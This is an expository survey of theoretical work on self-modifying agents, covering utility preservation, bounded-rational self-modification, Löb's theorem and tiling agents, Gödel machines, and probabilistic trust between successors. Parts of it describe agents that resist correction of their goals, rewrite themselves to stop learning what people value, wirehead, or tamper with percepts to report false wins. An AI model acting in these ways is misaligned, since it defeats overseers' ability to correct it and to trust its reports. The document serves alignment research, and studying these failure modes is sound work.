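A hedonistic agent judges each future step by the utility function it will have then. An ignorant agent uses its present utility function but assumes it will keep following its present policy, even if it installs a new one. A realistic agent also uses its present utility function, but takes into account that a newly installed policy will choose its later actions.

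Everitt and colleagues describe an agent that plays chess through a text interface and finds a bug that lets it enter a command to set its own utility to 1 forever. Suppose that good play averages 0.5 utility per step, and that after the command the agent would play carelessly and average 0.1 by its original utility function. The table gives the values on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Type of agent | Keep playing | Enter the command | Choice |
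|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 0.5 | 1 | Enters the command |
| Ignorant | 0.5 | 0.5 | Indifferent |
| Realistic | 0.5 | 0.1 | Keeps playing |

There is a theorem for each type of agent. For a hedonistic agent, it is always optimal to install a utility function that is 1 everywhere, which then rates all behaviour equally. In the worst case, the agent cares only about surviving to enjoy its utility and could be hard to stop.

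An ignorant agent calculates the same value whether or not it modifies itself, provided that the available policies do not depend on past modifications. It therefore has no incentive either to damage itself or to avoid doing so, and may damage itself by accident. Everitt and colleagues expect most agents designed on the dualistic model to behave this way.

If a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later installs also acts optimally by the original utility function. A policy that would act badly after some percept would have a lower expected value, because the agent's beliefs give every percept a positive probability. An optimal agent would therefore have installed something better. The same argument applies to the new policy at the next step. The guarantee covers only histories that the agent can reach, so an installed policy may still contain bad instructions for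 other situations.

*Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) had already shown that an agent which modifies itself only for a strict gain will not change its utility function. The theorem about realistic agents is stronger because it covers every optimal policy, however the agent breaks ties. It also allows useful modifications, such as switching to a faster program with the same behaviour, which a blanket penalty on self-modification would discourage.

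But a realistic agent protects its original utility function even if that function is wrong, and will resist attempts to correct it. If its utility function is supposed to change as it learns what people value, it may rewrite itself so that it stops learning. Thompson sampling usually lowers expected reward under the agent's own beliefs, so a realistic agent may also replace it with a policy that does not explore, and lose the guarantee of eventual optimality. Finally, the theorem doesn't rule out the agent tampering with its percepts, for example by changing the chess program so that it always reports a win.

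Everitt and colleagues also assume that the agent knows what each modification will do. A real agent would have to find this out. Demski and Garrabrant describe an obstacle, arising from Löb's theorem, for an agent that relies on proofs about a more powerful successor.

### Agents that optimise imperfectly

The theorem about realistic agents requires perfect optimisation. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) examines agents that fall slightly short of perfect rationality in one of four ways. The table gives upper bounds on the loss for an agent with a discount factor of 0.9, with values again scaled between 0 and 1.

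| Imperfection | Size of the error | Upper bound on the loss | Can it grow with time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimisation | First choice within 0.01 of the best value | 0.01 at step 1, 0.08 at step 21, everything from step 45 | Yes |
| Utility function | Off by at most 0.01 at each step | 0.02 | No |
| Beliefs | Percept probabilities off by at most 0.01 | 0.17 | No |
| Discount factor | 0.9 when the correct factor is 0.99 | 0.87 | No |

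Only the losses from imperfect optimisation can compound. An agent whose policy is within ε of optimal at step 1 may lose as much as ε/γᵗ⁻¹ in expectation from step t on, up to the maximum possible loss, because losses at step t are discounted by a factor of γᵗ⁻¹ when evaluated at step 1.

Suppose, for example, that the agent installs a chain of policies that act perfectly for 44 steps and as badly as possible after that. With a discount factor of 0.9, the loss in value measured from step 1 is 0.9⁴⁴, or about 0.0097, so an agent with a tolerance of 0.01 may accept it. At step 45, the agent can expect no further reward. With a discount factor of 0.99, the loss falls below the same tolerance after 459 steps. In both cases, the agent is safe for about one effective horizon.

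The bound is an average over possible percepts, so performance can deteriorate sooner after some of them. Tětek and colleagues point out that an agent can lose almost everything after particular percepts, however small ε is. For instance, it could install a policy that fails completely after one sufficiently rare percept.

An agent that cannot rewrite itself does better only if it stays within ε of the optimum at every step, which we would expect if it keeps using the same decision procedure. If it only had to be nearly optimal at step 1, it too could follow a fixed policy that acts well for 44 steps and then badly. Self-modification is dangerous because it lets the agent replace the procedure that would have kept later errors small.

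Whether this matters depends on why the discount factor was chosen. If people care as little about the distant future as the factor implies, they lose at most ε by using the agent. But designers may have chosen the factor only because planning further ahead is too difficult, in which case the later losses still matter to people.

Errors in the agent's knowledge, by contrast, stay the same. An agent with a wrong utility function, wrong beliefs or a wrong discount factor still optimises perfectly by its own standards, so by the theorem about realistic agents, it won't install anything worse by those standards. The error can still be serious from the start. With a discount factor of 0.9, an agent values a reward of 1 in each of the first seven steps at 0.52 and a reward of 1 at every step after that at 0.48, so it prefers the early rewards. With the correct factor of 0.99, the values are 0.07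 and 0.93, and it would prefer the later ones.

Tětek and colleagues also say that the theorem about realistic agents holds only with probability 1. An exception would need a percept of probability zero, and both papers assume that the agent's beliefs rule this out, so the correction seems to make no difference here.

These are worst-case results, and an actual agent may decline much more slowly or not at all. The analysis leaves out human correction and assumes the agent has no explicit knowledge of its errors. Tětek and colleagues leave open whether an agent that could reason about its errors would be more reluctant to modify itself.

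### Self-modification and learning from limited data

Recent work examines whether an agent can still learn after modifying itself. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) looks for conditions under which self-modification preserves distribution-free guarantees, which hold whatever process generates the data. According to *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026), Wang and colleagues found in 2025 that such guarantees are preserved only if there is a fixed limit on the capacity of all the models the agent could reach by modifying itself. Capacity measures how many different patterns a family of models can fit.

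A standard statistical bound shows why capacity matters. Suppose a learner chooses among 1,000 models using 10,000 independent examples. With 95% confidence, each model's error rate on the examples is within about 2.3 percentage points of its true error rate. Now suppose the learner can edit itself into any of 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ models, enough to fit every possible set of yes-or-no answers to the 10,000 examples. The margin grows to about 59 points, so the bound no longer guarantees that a model that does well on the examples will do well on new ones.

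The limit has to cover every model the agent might reach, because the agent uses the data to decide which modifications to make. Each modification may improve performance on past data but still move the agent into a family of models too large for the data it has. A realistic agent could make this mistake too if it misjudged how a modification would affect later learning. An agent that loses the guarantee may still learn well from the data it receives.

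*Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* applies this to human oversight. Human feedback also provides a limited amount of data, so an agent whose capacity can grow without limit may fail to generalise from the corrections. Realistic agents resist correction because it conflicts with their goals, but this agent could fail to learn from correction even without that conflict.

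*A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) considers a more limited kind of self-modification, in which a language model stays fixed and the agent rewrites only the prompts, tools and code around it. Fixing the model does not by itself limit capacity, because the code can still grow. The theory assumes that users' tasks do not depend on the agent, so it does not cover users who adapt their requests to what they know about its policy.

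## Löb's theorem and agents that must prove their successors safe

A realistic agent keeps its goals when it rewrites itself, but only if it knows what each rewrite will do. The strictest way to know this is to prove it. In *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, Fallenstein and Soares (2014) study agents that adopt a new program only after proving it is good enough. They find that such an agent either cannot approve even an exact copy of itself or approves plans that never achieve anything.

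Their model builds on the one in Orseau and Ring's *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012), where agents are part of their own environment. The environment can change the agent's policy, and rewards depend on the resulting sequence of policies. Unlike AIXI, which assumes that its later selves will choose well, an agent in this model has to check that they will, even if it plans to leave its code unchanged.

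Fallenstein and Soares simplify this to a single choice. The agent makes an observation o and takes an action a, which also determines the program it will run next. EU(o, a) is the expected utility of that action. The agent has a fallback policy, such as doing nothing, and a "suggester", a clever program that the designers do not fully trust. The suggester proposes an action together with a formal proof that

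EU(o, a) ≥ EU(o, fallback action).

The agent checks the proof and takes the suggested action if the proof is valid. Otherwise, it follows its fallback policy. As long as everything provable in its proof system is true, the agent does at least as well as the fallback policy, however unreliable the suggester is.

### Löb's theorem

A formal theory T consists of axioms and rules of inference, and a program can check any proof in it. Proofs are strings of symbols, so we can encode them as numbers. If T includes basic arithmetic, its language can therefore express the statement "T proves P", which we write as □P.

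If we trust T, we believe "if □P, then P" for every P, where □P means that T proves P. But T cannot prove all these statements unless it is inconsistent. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that a consistent theory of this kind cannot prove its own consistency, which amounts to "if □P, then P" when P is "0 = 1". Martin Löb proved the general result in 1955 that if T proves "if □P, then P", then T proves P.

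The proof uses a sentence L that is equivalent to "if □L, then P". Such a sentence exists by the same method that Gödel used to construct a sentence about its own provability. Suppose T proves "if □P, then P". Then T can also prove the following:

1. If □L, then T proves "if □L, then P", because that is what L amounts to.
2. If □L, then T also proves □L, because T can verify any proof in T.
3. So if □L, then □P, by combining the two proofs.
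4. So if □L, then P, by the assumption about P.
5. Step 4 is L itself, so T has now proved L, and it can verify this proof to establish □L.
6. P follows from steps 4 and 5.

Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, points out that the argument also works if □ means "the agent knows" or "the agent believes". In the standard logic of knowledge, whatever an agent knows is true. If the agent can also consider self-referential sentences, Löb's theorem implies that it knows every statement, including the false ones. One can block the argument by giving up one of its premises, such as the premise that an agent who believes something also believes that it believes it. An agent that relies on proofs in an ordinary theory cannot give up this premise, because step 2 holds for all such theories.

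### Why an agent cannot approve a copy of itself

Suppose the agent is considering an action that installs a successor of the same design. The successor has its own suggester, checks proofs in a theory T′, and has a fallback policy at least as good as the agent's. The agent would like to argue as follows:

1. The successor will either take its fallback action or take some action a′ for which it has found a proof in T′ that a′ is at least as good.
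2. If T′ proves that a′ is at least as good, then a′ is at least as good.
3. So the successor will do at least as well as its fallback policy.
4. That policy is at least as good as the agent's own fallback, so installing the successor is too.

The agent can prove step 1 by inspecting the successor's code. Step 2 is harder because the agent doesn't know which action the successor will choose, so it must prove this step for every possible observation and action. If T′ is the same theory as T, Löb's theorem implies that T can prove step 2 only if it already proves that every action is at least as good as the fallback. For example, if the successor's fallback is worth 0.5 and its other actions are worth 0.3 and 0.8, T would have to prove that 0.3 is at least 0.5.

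This is the Löbian obstacle, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). It matters most when the successor is much more intelligent than the agent, the case Fallenstein and Soares discuss in *Vingean Reflection*. If the agent could predict the successor's action, it could evaluate that action itself, but a more intelligent successor is useful partly because it finds actions that the agent would not.

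*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (Weaver, 2013) gives simpler examples. A machine may take an action once it has verified a statement A. It builds an assistant that uses the same theory, and the assistant reports that it has proved A. The machine can conclude only that A is provable, so it must check the assistant's proof line by line, although it knows it will find no mistake. The machine may even have a short proof that A is provable when every proof of A is too long to write down.

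The designers could let the machine act whenever it proves that A is provable. This rule solves both of these cases, but not the case where the machine proves "either A is true or A is provable" but cannot prove either half. The rule also fails for some general statements. Let A(n) be "n does not encode a proof of 0 = 1 in T". T can prove that A(n) is provable for every n. If n encodes no such proof, a finite check proves A(n), and if n does encode one, T is inconsistent and proves everything. But T cannot prove that A(n) holds for every n, because that would prove T's own consistency.

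### The button that the agent never presses

If a theory supplies the missing step with an axiom that everything provable in that same theory is true, then by Gödel's theorem it is inconsistent and can be used to justify any action. Fallenstein and Soares show that even reasoning that sounds sensible can lead to a bad decision.

An agent wants to press a button once and doesn't care when. Its utility is 1 if it ever presses the button and 0 if it never does. At each step it can press the button, which is its fallback action, or wait with its code unchanged. At step 1 it reasons as follows:

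1. If I wait now, then at step 2 I will either press the button or wait again.
2. If I press it at step 2, my utility is 1.
3. If I wait at step 2, I will have proved that waiting is as good as pressing. Since whatever I prove is true, I will still press the button later, and my utility is again 1.
4. So waiting now is as good as pressing now, and I may wait.

The same reasoning applies at step 2 and every later step, so the agent never presses the button and its utility is 0. Fallenstein and Soares call this the procrastination paradox. In the last section, an agent that looked only two steps ahead also postponed its reward forever because its preferences kept changing. This agent has fixed preferences and procrastinates because it trusts a later self that makes the same argument. Discounting would stop this argument, since waiting would then be worth less than pressing now, but it would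 not make the theory consistent.

If the agent uses ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, it cannot prove step 3, so it falls back to pressing the button immediately. A good solution to the Löbian obstacle has to allow safe rewrites without allowing this kind of delay.

Löb's theorem can also help agents cooperate. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) discusses DupocBot, a program for the prisoner's dilemma that reads its opponent's code and cooperates only if it finds a short enough proof that the opponent will cooperate. If there is a short proof that two copies of DupocBot cooperate with each other, each copy finds it and cooperates. Given this implication, a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length implies that such a proof exists once the limit is high enough, so both copies cooperate. In the button example, by contrast, a proof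 that the agent will press the button later only makes the agent wait again.

### Remedies that limit trust

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call agents that approve successors of the same design "tiling" agents, because the design repeats like a tile. The simplest way around the obstacle is to give each successor a weaker theory. Let T₀ be ZFC, and let each Tₙ₊₁ add to Tₙ the axiom that whatever Tₙ proves is true. These theories are all consistent under a standard assumption about very large infinite sets. An agent using T₇ can approve a successor using T₆, which can approve one using T₅, and so on down to T₀.

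In the button example, this agent waits seven times and then presses the button. It can rewrite itself only seven times, and each successor can prove less than its predecessor. Starting with T₁₀₀₀ would allow a larger but still finite number of rewrites.

*Tiling Agents* also describes parametric trust, which lets all successors use the same theory. The theory contains a symbol κ that stands for an unspecified natural number. If κ is greater than 0 and a successor proves a statement about κ, the agent may infer the same statement about κ − 1.

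Suppose an action is acceptable if nothing bad happens now or in the next κ steps. The successor takes over one step later and proves that nothing bad will happen then or in the κ steps after that. The agent can rely on this proof for only κ − 1 of those later steps, so its assurance ends κ steps from now. It only has to check the present step itself, and its successors can repeat the argument indefinitely. However, the agent can't simply believe what its successor proves, and its goal must still work when κ is replaced by κ − 1. A goal such as "finish the bridge within κ steps" is a problem because κ might be 0, and the agent can't finish a bridge immediately. For the same reason, an agent that must press a button within κ steps has to press it now.

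A third approach uses a sequence of theories T₀, T₁, T₂, ..., each of which proves that the next is reliable for a certain kind of statement. Fallenstein showed in 2013 that there is an infinite sequence of this kind in which every theorem is true, so the agent never runs out of successors. The statements must have the form "for every number m, a certain computable check succeeds", such as "for every number m, the AI does not destroy the world up to time m". "The agent will eventually press the button" does not have this form, because no finite period of waiting would refute it.

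Fallenstein and Soares outline how to apply this to discounted rewards, if the rewards and weights are computable. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9, the fallback earns 0.5 per step, and a new action earns only 0.4 for the first 23 steps. Even if the new action earned 1 at every later step and the fallback earned nothing, the new action would still be worse, with a value of about 0.453 compared with 0.456. If an action is worse than the fallback, some finite calculation of this kind will always show it, so "this action is at least as good" has the required form.

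Weaver's remedy replaces truth with "assertibility", roughly, having a perfect rational justification. In his system one can infer from A that A is assertible, but not the reverse, and one cannot assume that every statement about assertibility is either true or false. The system can then prove that all its own theorems are assertible. If the designers let a machine act whenever it proves that A is assertible, it can rely on its assistant's report and act in the other cases too.

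Weaver also proves that if the original theory is sound, his system never proves that a false statement of arithmetic is assertible. This seems to rule out the endless delay. If the agent is a program in a computable world, "the agent will eventually press the button" is a statement of arithmetic. An agent that waited only after proving this statement assertible could not wait forever, because it would then have proved a false statement assertible. However, the machine cannot infer that A is true from its assertibility, so the designers themselves have to justify acting on assertibility.

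### The Gödel machine

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) proposed the best-known design for an agent that improves itself through proofs. A Gödel machine starts with any program for interacting with its environment and a second program that searches for proofs. Its axioms describe its hardware, its initial code, its utility function and whatever its designers know about the environment. The machine can rewrite any part of its software, including the proof searcher, but only after proving that the rewrite has higher expected utility than leaving the code as it is.

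Schmidhuber proves that every such rewrite is globally optimal, meaning that making it now is better than waiting for the searcher to find another. Leaving the code unchanged includes the option of finding a better rewrite later, so the required proof already accounts for all later rewrites.

The theorem assumes that the axioms are consistent, but the axioms about utility must also be true, because a consistent theory can still prove false statements. For example, if T is consistent, so is T with the added axiom that T is inconsistent. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the machine will ever find a rewrite. As Schmidhuber acknowledges, the machine must ignore every improvement that it cannot prove useful, and in some environments it can never prove any rewrite useful.

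Fallenstein and Soares argue that the Löbian obstacle makes such proofs hard to find. The machine cannot prove that a successor with the same theory is reliable. It also has trouble proving that any action is strictly better than keeping its present code. Because it cannot prove that its theory is consistent, it cannot rule out that its proof searcher might happen to approve the best possible policy on the basis of a faulty proof.

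This objection does not seem to affect all of Schmidhuber's examples. In one of them, the machine can earn the maximum reward by pressing a lever repeatedly, but its initial program begins with a long set-up phase that earns nothing. No policy can do better than the maximum reward, so the machine can prove, without knowing whether its theory is consistent, that it should start pressing the lever. The objection applies when the present code might, by luck, do better than the proposed rewrite.

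Recent self-improving programs use tests instead of proofs. *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, by Wang, Piękos, Schmidhuber and colleagues, studies coding agents that edit their own code. Such systems usually build on the versions with the highest benchmark scores, but the paper finds that a high score does not reliably indicate how much a version can improve through further edits.

### Agents that rely on probabilities

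In 2013, Stuart Armstrong replied that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities. Löb's theorem prevents an agent from proving that its successor's conclusions are always true, but not from considering them very likely to be true. His argument removes the formal obstacle but does not show that a probabilistic agent would approve a successor like itself. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches the first results of this kind for agents that maximise expected utility. These agents use versions of updateless decision theory, in which an agent chooses a policy for all possible observations in advance.

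These results assume that the agent is logically omniscient, so it already knows everything that follows from its beliefs. A real agent needs proofs because it lacks this knowledge. The post *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* tries to weaken the related assumption that the agent knows its later self will choose the best action. It argues that if this belief is off by some amount, no self-modification looks better by more than that amount. The agent still has to learn enough for the error to tend to zero, and the post does not show that it will.

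An agent that reasons with probabilities can still delay forever. Fallenstein and Soares report that a system by Paul Christiano and colleagues, which uses probabilities to get around the obstacle, suffers from almost the same procrastination paradox. An agent that always gave its successor a 0.1% chance of failing would press the button at once, because waiting would be worth 0.999 instead of 1. But the same doubt would make it reject a safe rewrite if the possible loss outweighed the expected improvement. Reflective oracles give agents consistent probabilities for one another's actions, but no computer can run them exactly.

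Fallenstein and Soares expect formal proof to remain useful when an agent needs to be very confident about a successor's code. Proofs about how the code will affect the world are less certain. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) notes that an agent based on proof must still assume a prior over environments, and that it must assume its memory is reliable even to find correlations in its past observations.

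Later work places the problem within the broader question of when one intelligence can trust another. *Seeking Collaborators* suggests using tiling results to study when people can trust AI systems and whether those systems would interfere with human decisions. In his current work, described in the MATS mentor profile *Abram Demski*, Demski studies trust using logical inductors, which assign probabilities to mathematical statements and improve them over time. He represents human scientific and philosophical progress as one inductor and progress in AI as another, and asks when one should trust the other.
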